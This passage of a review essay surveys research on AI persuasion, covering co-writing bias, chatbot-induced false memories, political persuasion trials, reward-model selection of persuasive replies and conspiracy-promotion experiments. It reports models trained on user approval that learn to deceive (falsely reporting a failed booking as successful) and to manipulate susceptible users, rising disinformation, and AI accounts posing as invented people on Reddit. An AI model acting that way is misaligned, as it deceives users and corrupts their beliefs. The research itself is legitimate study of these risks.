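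The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. Participants reported closeness, absorption and attitudes at about the same time, and nobody randomly assigned them to feel close to an issue. The analysis also assumed that closeness comes before absorption, but absorption could come first. People who already favour spending on satellite security may find it easier to imagine an attack. The expert stories are another reason for caution, since they raised closeness but left attitudes almost unchanged.

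New information could explain part of the result on satellites. About 35% of the useful positive comments were about discovering how much of daily life, such as card payments and navigation, depends on satellites. A short list of those services might also have changed attitudes. The experiments didn't test such a list or include a group who wrote about the attack without AI suggestions, so they can't separate the effects of the facts, the personal details, the act of writing and the AI's help.

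Personal detail sometimes backfired. Many participants found the 14-month wait hard to believe, and others thought the satellite attack too apocalyptic. One objected to a suggested phone call to an aunt who had died. Some became so occupied with their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. People with a low opinion of AI changed their views about as much as everyone else.

The researchers measured everything straight after the writing, so they don't know whether the effects lasted a week. They also point out that the same method could make an invented danger feel personal. They regard it as a safeguard that participants knew the general subject beforehand and could reject any suggestion. But a company running such a system chooses the scenario and can leave out the warning.

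### Suggestions and explanations that people adopt

Research on co-writing with an opinionated model suggests that a warning may not help much. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested favourable phrases, some with one that suggested unfavourable phrases, and some without help. The assistant's suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

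Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar changes in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice the bias or think it had affected them. Telling them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The suggestions also influenced people more than the information in them could explain. People who have typed an opinion, or accepted it with a keystroke, may come to see it as their own, as Strandberg's participants did with their altered answers. Participants wrote opinion pieces rather than stories, so the experiments help to explain the As-If Machine by showing how writing with an AI can influence people even without a plot.

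People also rely more on a model when its predictions come with explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. The others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After every decision, participants found out whether they had been right.

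People who read an explanation tended to follow the prediction more often than people who saw only the prediction, although the difference was clear only for the neutral version. Their decisions were no more accurate, probably because they followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. People who saw no explanation were better at telling the two apart. The most persuasive style brought no further gain and slowed people down. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison between right and wrong predictions, so it needs repeating.

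The researchers call these explanations narratives, but most are better described as short arguments in prose. An explanation might cite a student's study hours and good attendance without telling what happened to her. The experiment is still relevant because a fluent account made people more willing to accept a conclusion without making it more likely to be true. The formal models of persuasion predict this effect.

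### False memories from a chatbot

Chatbots can affect what people remember as well as what they think. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and questioned them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. One group answered in a written survey, another talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot based on a language model, which confirmed wrong answers and elaborated on them. A control group had no misleading interview.

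People interviewed by the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who took the survey. The model misled them on about 36% of the false details. A week later they still had about as many false memories, and were more confident in them than the control group was in its own. The survey contained the same false details, so the chatbot's encouraging replies probably caused the additional false memories. A human interviewer could have the same effect, as the childhood-memory studies show, but a chatbot could interview thousands of people at once.

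In a 2025 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A summary containing subtle errors led to some false memories, and a chatbot that introduced such errors led to more. Conversation therefore seems to strengthen the effect of false information.

These experiments tested memories of a video or an article that participants had just seen and had no stake in. They don't show that a chatbot could convince Maya that she burned her hand at six. She could ask her mother, and she might be suspicious of a chatbot's claims about her childhood. But if she had already told the chatbot a lot about her childhood, it could add details that fit, and such details made suggestion more effective when human interviewers used them.

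### The comparisons that are missing

None of these experiments compared an AI story with an AI argument with the same facts, so we can't tell from them whether the story form adds anything. Researchers have also told chatbots to use storytelling as one of several strategies in political conversations, but those conversations can differ in their facts as well as their form.

In *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), participants heard either a human or an AI voice correct myths about COVID-19 vaccines, in a narrative or in another format. The human voice persuaded people more, and its advantage was greater when the message was a narrative. This suggests that an artificial-sounding voice may be at a greater disadvantage when telling a story than when stating facts. But the study varied who spoke, not who wrote the words, and AI voices have improved a great deal since.

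A better experiment would have a current model and a skilled person each write stories and arguments from the same facts about measles. Four groups would each read one kind of text, and a fifth would read nothing relevant. The researchers would need many examples of each kind, so that one unusually good story didn't decide the result, and would check every text for accuracy. They would ask readers how much they liked the text and what they believed, immediately and a month later. That would show whether the stories people enjoy most are also the ones that change their minds.

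Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 930 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the usual advantage of stories over other messages (d = 0.13). The As-If Machine experiments had about 300 per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23. Testing whether AI doubles the advantage of stories, from 0.13 to 0.26, would take about 1,860 people in each of the four main groups, or more than 7,400 in all. A company that already tests different versions of its product on millions of users could run that experiment in a day.

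## Experiments on AI persuasion and on training for appeal

The closest thing to a test of AI stories against AI arguments comes from research on political chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which language models tried to persuade people of positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

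### How storytelling compares with other strategies

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. One contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and each of the others described a strategy. Under the storytelling prompt, the model had to begin with a brief, emotional story about someone it had recently talked to online. Because it had no such acquaintance, it had to make one up. It then had to ask the user for similar experiences, work relevant facts into its stories and finish with a hopeful story about the future.

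The table shows how much each strategy added to the effect of the plain instruction. For the third experiment, which used some of the most advanced models of the time, it also gives the claim density, the number of checkable factual claims the model made in one conversation. The figures come from the supplement by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Strategy | Difference from the plain instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
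|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Any mixture of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeals to the user's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing (listening first) | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Telling the model to use stories made almost no difference. The true effect probably lies between about −0.5 and +0.4 points. The storytelling conversations still persuaded people about as well as those with the plain instruction, which moved people by 8.3 points. But laboratory experiments with human-written stories would suggest a much larger effect, since stories in those experiments had an average advantage of d = 0.13 over other messages. If the answers here had a standard deviation of 25, that advantage would be about 3 points, well outside the likely range.

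Hackenburg and colleagues explain the ranking mainly by claim density. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, although the uncertainty was very large (0.05 to 0.99). The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, the social norms prompt produced nearly as many claims as the debate prompt, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive than the plain instruction, while the debate prompt was 1.2 points more persuasive. Storytelling produced 2.6 more claims than the plain instruction, so it should have been about 0.8 points more persuasive, but it was 0.8 points less persuasive. This could be chance, or facts might count for less inside a story, or people might have disliked hearing a machine talk about an acquaintance.

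Tailoring the message to the user helped very little. The researchers gave some models the user's opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments also facts such as their age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The result gives no reason to expect that a story made for one person will be much more powerful than a story made for everyone, which many people who warn about AI storytelling assume. It isn't direct evidence about tailored stories, though, because the researchers tested tailored conversations of all kinds.

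Facts may not be the best strategy for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same facts-and-evidence prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction. The prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking the model's side from about 20 percentage points to 11.

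Chen and colleagues also had a language model compare conversations, and it suggested ten strategies that might explain why some were more persuasive than others. Conversations with more calls to action, such as advice to phone a state representative, tended to show larger changes of opinion, but those with more sources and numbers did not. These are correlations, and a model may suggest phoning a representative because the user has already been persuaded. Storytelling isn't among the ten strategies, but the method looked for differences between models and prompts, so it could have missed a strategy they all used.

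### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

If claim density explains AI persuasion, a model has an advantage over a person because it can write several paragraphs of claims in a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people, who talked by text to either an AI model or a human persuader without being told which. The models used the facts-and-evidence prompt when discussing politics.

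The human persuaders were experienced. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
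|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

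The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

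This is good evidence that speed and length matter, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves do, because slowing the AI changed several things at once. Participants enjoyed the slower conversations less, felt less understood, and had more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people little opportunity to argue back. If so, a stream of facts could reduce counterarguing, an effect researchers have often attributed to stories.

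Some of the human persuaders used stories. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. The AI beat these persuaders by 6.0 points, and they persuaded no better than people who relied on facts. The results don't show how well stories worked alone, because the researchers counted these approaches together and persuaders chose their own approach. A persuader might have turned to a story only when the facts weren't working.

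The AI's effect had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among these participants, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, when participants had a new bonus to share, neither effect was detectable.

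### Were these tests fair to stories?

The 2025 experiments measured the effect of each strategy straight after the conversation, which may have put stories at a disadvantage. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment with product reviews, statistics moved people slightly more than stories at first, but stories had about twice the effect a day later. When a model lists 20 facts about immigration, they are also easy to forget, because people easily confuse one figure with another. The surveys taken months after the 2026 political conversations can't show whether stories have a more lasting effect, because every AI in those conversations used facts.

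The topic may also matter, since participants judged government policies, where facts and figures are directly relevant. Stories have done better in laboratory experiments when people felt personally threatened, and they seem to affect intentions more than beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Stories might be better at prompting action, but the comparison of eight strategies measured only opinions.

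A chatbot also differs from a canvasser as a storyteller. When a canvasser tells a voter about an immigrant she knows, the voter learns that the experience happened to a real person and that the canvasser cares about it. A chatbot has no friends or past, so it can only tell someone else's story or an invented one. Participants in the 2025 study had read a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI. Chu and Liu found that readers who believed AI had written a story were less absorbed in it and agreed with it less. A chatbot could avoid this effect by passing for human, but it would then be deceiving the user about what it is as well as about the story.

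Nine minutes of typed conversation also leave little room for a plot. Listeners in Rwanda followed the same characters for a year, whereas a chatbot's story was probably a few sentences long, and the user interrupted it with a reply. Stories are more often one-way messages, and the effects of one-way messages lasted relatively well. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o initially moved people about 3 points more than a 200-word message did, but a month later the remaining effects were 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message.

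None of these objections applies to the narrower question the experiment answered, which was whether telling a chatbot to use stories makes it more persuasive in short text conversations about politics. Plenty of people have such conversations, and the facts-and-evidence prompt did well under the same conditions. So a political campaign that told its chatbot to use stories in 2025 would probably have gained nothing by it. The experiment provides much less evidence about a serial drama, a novel or a companion chatbot that tells stories every evening for a year.

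### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Developers don't have to tell a model which strategy to use. They can instead reward whatever works, which is how the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues trained models for persuasion. They built a reward model and used it as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, along with how far each person's opinion had moved.
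2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from a conversation that was still going on. This copy was the reward model.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies each time its turn came.
4. The reward model scored each reply by how persuasive it was likely to be, and the system sent the user the one with the highest score.

The reward model chose among the persuading model's replies but did not change how that model wrote them. This method made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, compared with an average effect of 7.3 points without it. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, possibly because their replies at each turn were too similar to offer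 much choice.

The share of the Llama models' claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. In the example with 100 measles stories, picking the most appealing one reduced accuracy below average only if appeal and accuracy conflicted. The Llama replies seem to have had a mild conflict of this kind. The companies' own models showed no clear loss of accuracy from this selection.

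Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had the opposite effect on accuracy. Their claims became more accurate, by 4.9 percentage points, but hardly more persuasive. If the two effects add up, a model trained this way that then used the reward model would be more persuasive and more accurate than one with neither. So training for persuasion doesn't have to make a model less truthful, and the result depends on what the model imitates and what the developer rewards.

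The largest losses of accuracy came with a newer version of GPT-4o and with the facts-and-evidence prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's post-training between the two versions, and outsiders don't know how. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made about 9, of which 78% were accurate. That is roughly 17 true claims and 11 false ones per conversation, compared with 7 true and 2 false.

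Inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one Llama model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims may be a by-product of having to keep producing evidence, since a model will run out of facts it can state reliably and start making claims it is more likely to get wrong.

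Optimising a model for persuasion doesn't always make it much more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They first trained it on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive material. Training it next on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective (d = 0.30). A further stage, which trained it to prefer whichever of two arguments for the same claim had moved readers more, added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

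Imitation helped the model here but not in the UK experiments. The results may have differed because the models had different starting points. A model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites has more to learn about argument than one trained for ordinary conversation.

### Training for approval

Few companies train their chatbots to change political opinions, but many more have a reason to train them to win sales, attention or a thumbs-up. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when models compete for an audience's approval by having small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then training them on the versions that a simulated audience preferred.

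In the main examples, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation in campaign messages by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common false claims became. The increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from individual simulated users, in settings such as booking travel, asking for advice and talking about personal problems. Some models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users who believed this gave better ratings. In another test, only 2% of the users rewarded manipulative answers. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly towards nearly everyone else. A company that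 checked a few hundred typical conversations could easily miss this.

Language models played the audience in both studies. Real customers might notice a lie sooner, or complain when they arrived at the hotel and had no room. The experiments are also about sales, votes and advice more than stories. Readers of fiction want invented events, so inventing them isn't deceptive in the way that falsely reporting a successful booking is. Rewarding approval is therefore likely to cause the same problem in storytelling mainly when readers take the story as true or pick up facts about the real world from it.

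### Training models to write better stories

Researchers have done less to train models for stories than for arguments or code. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, surveyed work that applies theories of narrative to language models. They found that researchers who wanted better stories almost always wrote better prompts, and that no training method for this purpose had become established. They recommend measuring particular qualities of a story instead of a single "narrative quality" score. Such measures would also give developers something more definite to reward.

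Outside that tradition, several groups have built rewards for fiction or for creative writing more broadly, and these rewards measure quite different things. In 2025, Daniel Fein and colleagues collected about 44,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and trained reward models to predict which story in each pair had received more upvotes. The best model agreed with human preferences 78% of the time.

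Chakrabarty, whose team compared fine-tuned models with trained writers, also worked with other colleagues to train a reward model on passages that experienced writers had edited. They assumed that the edited version of each passage was better. When the model picked the best of several AI drafts, experienced writers agreed with its choice about two thirds of the time.

Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata used published novels, which required no ratings. Their model read a summary of a book so far and planned the next chapter. Its reward depended on how much more predictable the plan made the novelist's actual chapter. Readers generally preferred chapters based on these plans to those from untrained models. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* used a second language model to judge each story against principles from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, who described plots as moving from a stable situation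 through a disruption to a new stability.

So the reward may be popularity, an editor's taste, resemblance to a real novel or a well-formed plot. None of these depends on whether a story is accurate about the world, although readers or editors may notice mistakes. Rewarding resemblance to real novels might also make a model's stories a little more accurate, since many novelists do their research.

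Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a model for story quality and then measured the accuracy of its stories or what readers believed afterwards. The drop in accuracy among the Llama models is the closest evidence, but they were rewarded for changing opinions. Rewarding a model for pleasing readers of fiction might not reduce its accuracy, or might reduce it more, because fiction gives a model more freedom to invent.

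In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on readers' story ratings, and have both write several hundred realistic stories about illness. Doctors would check what each story implied about symptoms, risks and treatment, without knowing which model had written it. Other people would read the stories and estimate, for example, how often measles puts a child in hospital. Accuracy might require giving up very little appeal, and researchers could measure how much by training a third copy with an added penalty for medical errors.

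### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Giving a model an instruction may be a simpler safeguard than retraining it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested an instruction using conspiracy theories. These are closer to storytelling than most political debates are, because they usually have a plot in which powerful people secretly arrange an event for their own reasons. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated how likely it was to be true before and after a language model argued for or against it.

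The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers had another AI system check the claims, and counted those that scored below 40 out of 100 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
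|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the model spread conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. Participants also thought the model made stronger arguments and was more collaborative when it promoted a theory, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already found plausible. The truth had some advantage among people who changed their minds a great deal. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

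These effects are much larger than those Nera and colleagues found with *The X-Files*, which made viewers no more inclined to believe in conspiracies. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the model discussed a theory the participant had chosen, while all the viewers saw the same plot about aliens. Still, a typed conversation with about a dozen checkable claims bearing on the theory changed beliefs more than an exciting conspiracy plot did.

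The accuracy instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. The instruction did not measurably reduce the model's effect when it was arguing against a conspiracy.

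The instruction still left the model able to mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory increased belief by 5 points with the instruction and by about 11 without it. A model can truthfully mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave the user to conclude that the government still does. Checking each claim separately won't catch this. It is close to what Schwartzstein and Sunderam described, in which the persuader can't change the facts but can suggest what they mean.

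The fourth experiment compared newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the theories, by 16 to 23 points. The share of false claims ranged from 41% for Claude to 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. The difference comes largely from whether a model complies with a request to mislead, which its developer can influence.

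Believing a conspiracy theory more didn't make people much more willing to share it. When participants wrote an imaginary social media post, the models that promoted conspiracy theories produced at most a small increase in posts supporting those theories. The models that argued against a theory had a much larger effect on what people said they would post. People may worry about their reputation when they repeat something doubtful in public.

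Corrections also worked well. In the first three experiments, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy were told that the model had misled them, and they went through its false claims in a second conversation. In the first two, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour went from 49% to 99% and then to 10%. Musolff and colleagues, by contrast, found that false stories kept influencing people after a correction. A long conversation that answers each claim may be a better correction than a notice, and the corrections in these experiments came within minutes.

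Costello and colleagues did not vary whether the model told a story, so it isn't clear how well an accuracy instruction would work on fiction. A model could follow the instruction in every sentence about Ana's son and still give him a complication that affects one child in a thousand. A reader who took the boy as typical would then badly overestimate the risk.

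## What has been observed in real use

Everyone in those experiments knew they were in a study, and the researchers paid most of them for their attention. Records of ordinary use rarely include a comparison group, but they cover situations that few experimenters would create, such as a stranger lying about his past to win an argument, or a man talking to one chatbot for 300 hours.

### Invented lives on a debating forum

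On Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them and explain why. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. A person checked the comments before posting them, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025).

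404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the experiment's AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments. The accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that a second model guessed posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that replies could be tailored to them.

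Nobody had lived these lives, so they gave readers false evidence, as the older student's invented cousin did for Maya.

According to the researchers' draft paper, posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised comments and 17% of those that were not personalised. Comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful contributors earned deltas 9% of the time, and human comments about 3% of the time. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* that the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users.

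A delta is a weak measure of persuasion. The forum's rules require posters to be open to changing their minds, and awarding a delta is partly a courtesy to someone who put effort into a reply. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed. The researchers also compared their AI comments with ones people had already written, rather than randomly assigning posts to human or AI replies. Many of the human comments may have been short, late or not serious attempts to persuade.

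The experiment is even weaker evidence about stories, because the researchers didn't vary whether a comment contained an invented biography. Tailoring comments to the reader added almost nothing to their persuasiveness, which matches the UK experiments on political chatbots. Linch contrasts the Reddit result with an internal OpenAI test, in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Lying might explain the difference, but contractors' ratings and deltas also measure different things. Linch considers how easily the model lied more informative than its ranking, since real manipulators would lie too.

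The researchers eventually emailed the forum's moderators and apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators told members on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator. The researchers then dropped their plan to publish, so outsiders can't check the percentages against the full data.

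### AI in influence operations

In an influence operation, a government or company secretly poses as ordinary people or independent news outlets to sway opinion. Language models can supply such an operation with articles, comments and invented people. There is much stronger evidence that the models increase an operation's output than that they increase its effect.

The clearest evidence on output comes from DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University reported that the site had begun using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. It then published more than twice as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, participants found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. But they read the articles because the researchers asked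 them to, so the experiment didn't measure the effect on the site's own readers.

In an earlier study (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed Americans either real propaganda articles or versions written by GPT-3, now an old model. About 47% of those who read the originals agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions and 24% of those who read no article.

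AI developers' reports mostly describe influence operations that found no audience. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes a government response or a call to violence). According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), none of the five scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

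In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to manage more than 100 invented people on social media, each with consistent political views. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, although none of their posts went viral. These figures measure the operation's reach but not how many people it persuaded, since a post with few readers might persuade more people than one with many.

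False stories sometimes reach people with power. In late 2023 DCWeekly helped spread a claim that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid. The US senator Thom Tillis later said that colleagues had brought up yachts when arguing against more aid. But the claim began with a video, and AI rewriting was only part of how it spread. Opponents of aid also had other reasons to oppose it, so it isn't clear that the story changed anyone's vote.

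### Has AI persuasion failed to appear?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay recall an early warning that generative AI would bring a "tech-enabled Armageddon". By 2026, models could beat champion debaters in experiments. Tadepalli argues that people would have noticed by now if this ability carried over to politics.

His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost heavily and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one such campaign, 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more, which is about 2 or 3 of every 1,000 people contacted.

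The advertising figures are weak evidence, because the advertisement used AI to make pictures, not to argue with voters, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without it. The text-message figures are more informative, but they measure reach rather than persuasion. A very persuasive chatbot could still make no visible difference to an election if few voters reply to it. If the 1.7% of contacted voters who replied each became 10 percentage points more likely to support the candidate, support among all contacted voters would rise by only 0.17 points, which would be invisible in polls that were wrong by four points.

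Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between a voter receiving a message and accepting it. Participants in experiments have already received the message, but a campaign has to pay to reach people, and AI lowers the cost of persuasion much less once that expense is included. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Chen and colleagues' estimates come to $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Simon thinks getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

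Compelling stories might reach more people, since people choose to follow a drama but few choose to hear from a canvasser. The midterm evidence covers only advertisements and text messages, so it can't rule this out.

Linch weighs the same conflict and concludes that AI is probably more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. The estimate relies more on the lack of visible effects than on the experiments. Linch also suspects that experiments underestimate what models can do, because researchers face ethical and practical limits that a manipulator would ignore.

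A chatbot might also change someone's views slowly, nudging them a little each week without an argument they could notice and resist. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

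| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. With the participants split into three groups, an effect as small as 0.034 would also be hard to distinguish from zero. This study is the best evidence against the idea that slow, hidden persuasion explains the missing effects, but it tested only one kind of topic. Most people probably don't mention economic policy to a chatbot very often, so the hidden persuasion had few chances to work. It might have more chances on a topic that users raise every day, such as their marriage.

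Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. But the 21-point change shows how much such a conversation can affect someone who does have one, and many people choose to ask chatbots for opinions.

The remaining objection is that nobody is measuring the right thing. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that journalists can examine a political advertisement, but only the user sees a private conversation. Its example is a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her debts and divorce, and then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. The article also claims that personalised messages are 65% more persuasive, but the UK experiments give little reason to expect this. An effect that nobody has measured could as easily be zero as large.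 Still, the nurse's conversation would never appear in election results or a report on foreign propaganda, so researchers have to look for such cases in chat logs.

### When a chatbot confirms a user's story

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Two of the study's three main measures concerned users who left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The third, "reality distortion potential", was how far a conversation could lead the user to a false picture of events. The table gives its four levels, with an imaginary example in which Nadia suspects that Tom left the party early as part of a plot against her at work.

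| Level | Definition | What Claude might tell Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Tom could have left for many reasons, and she could ask him |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | Nothing about a wrong date in her account |
| Moderate | Endorses a doubtful belief or fails to challenge a misperception | Tom does seem to resent her |
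| Severe | Confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | She has uncovered a plot |

A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. It rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion, which is 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

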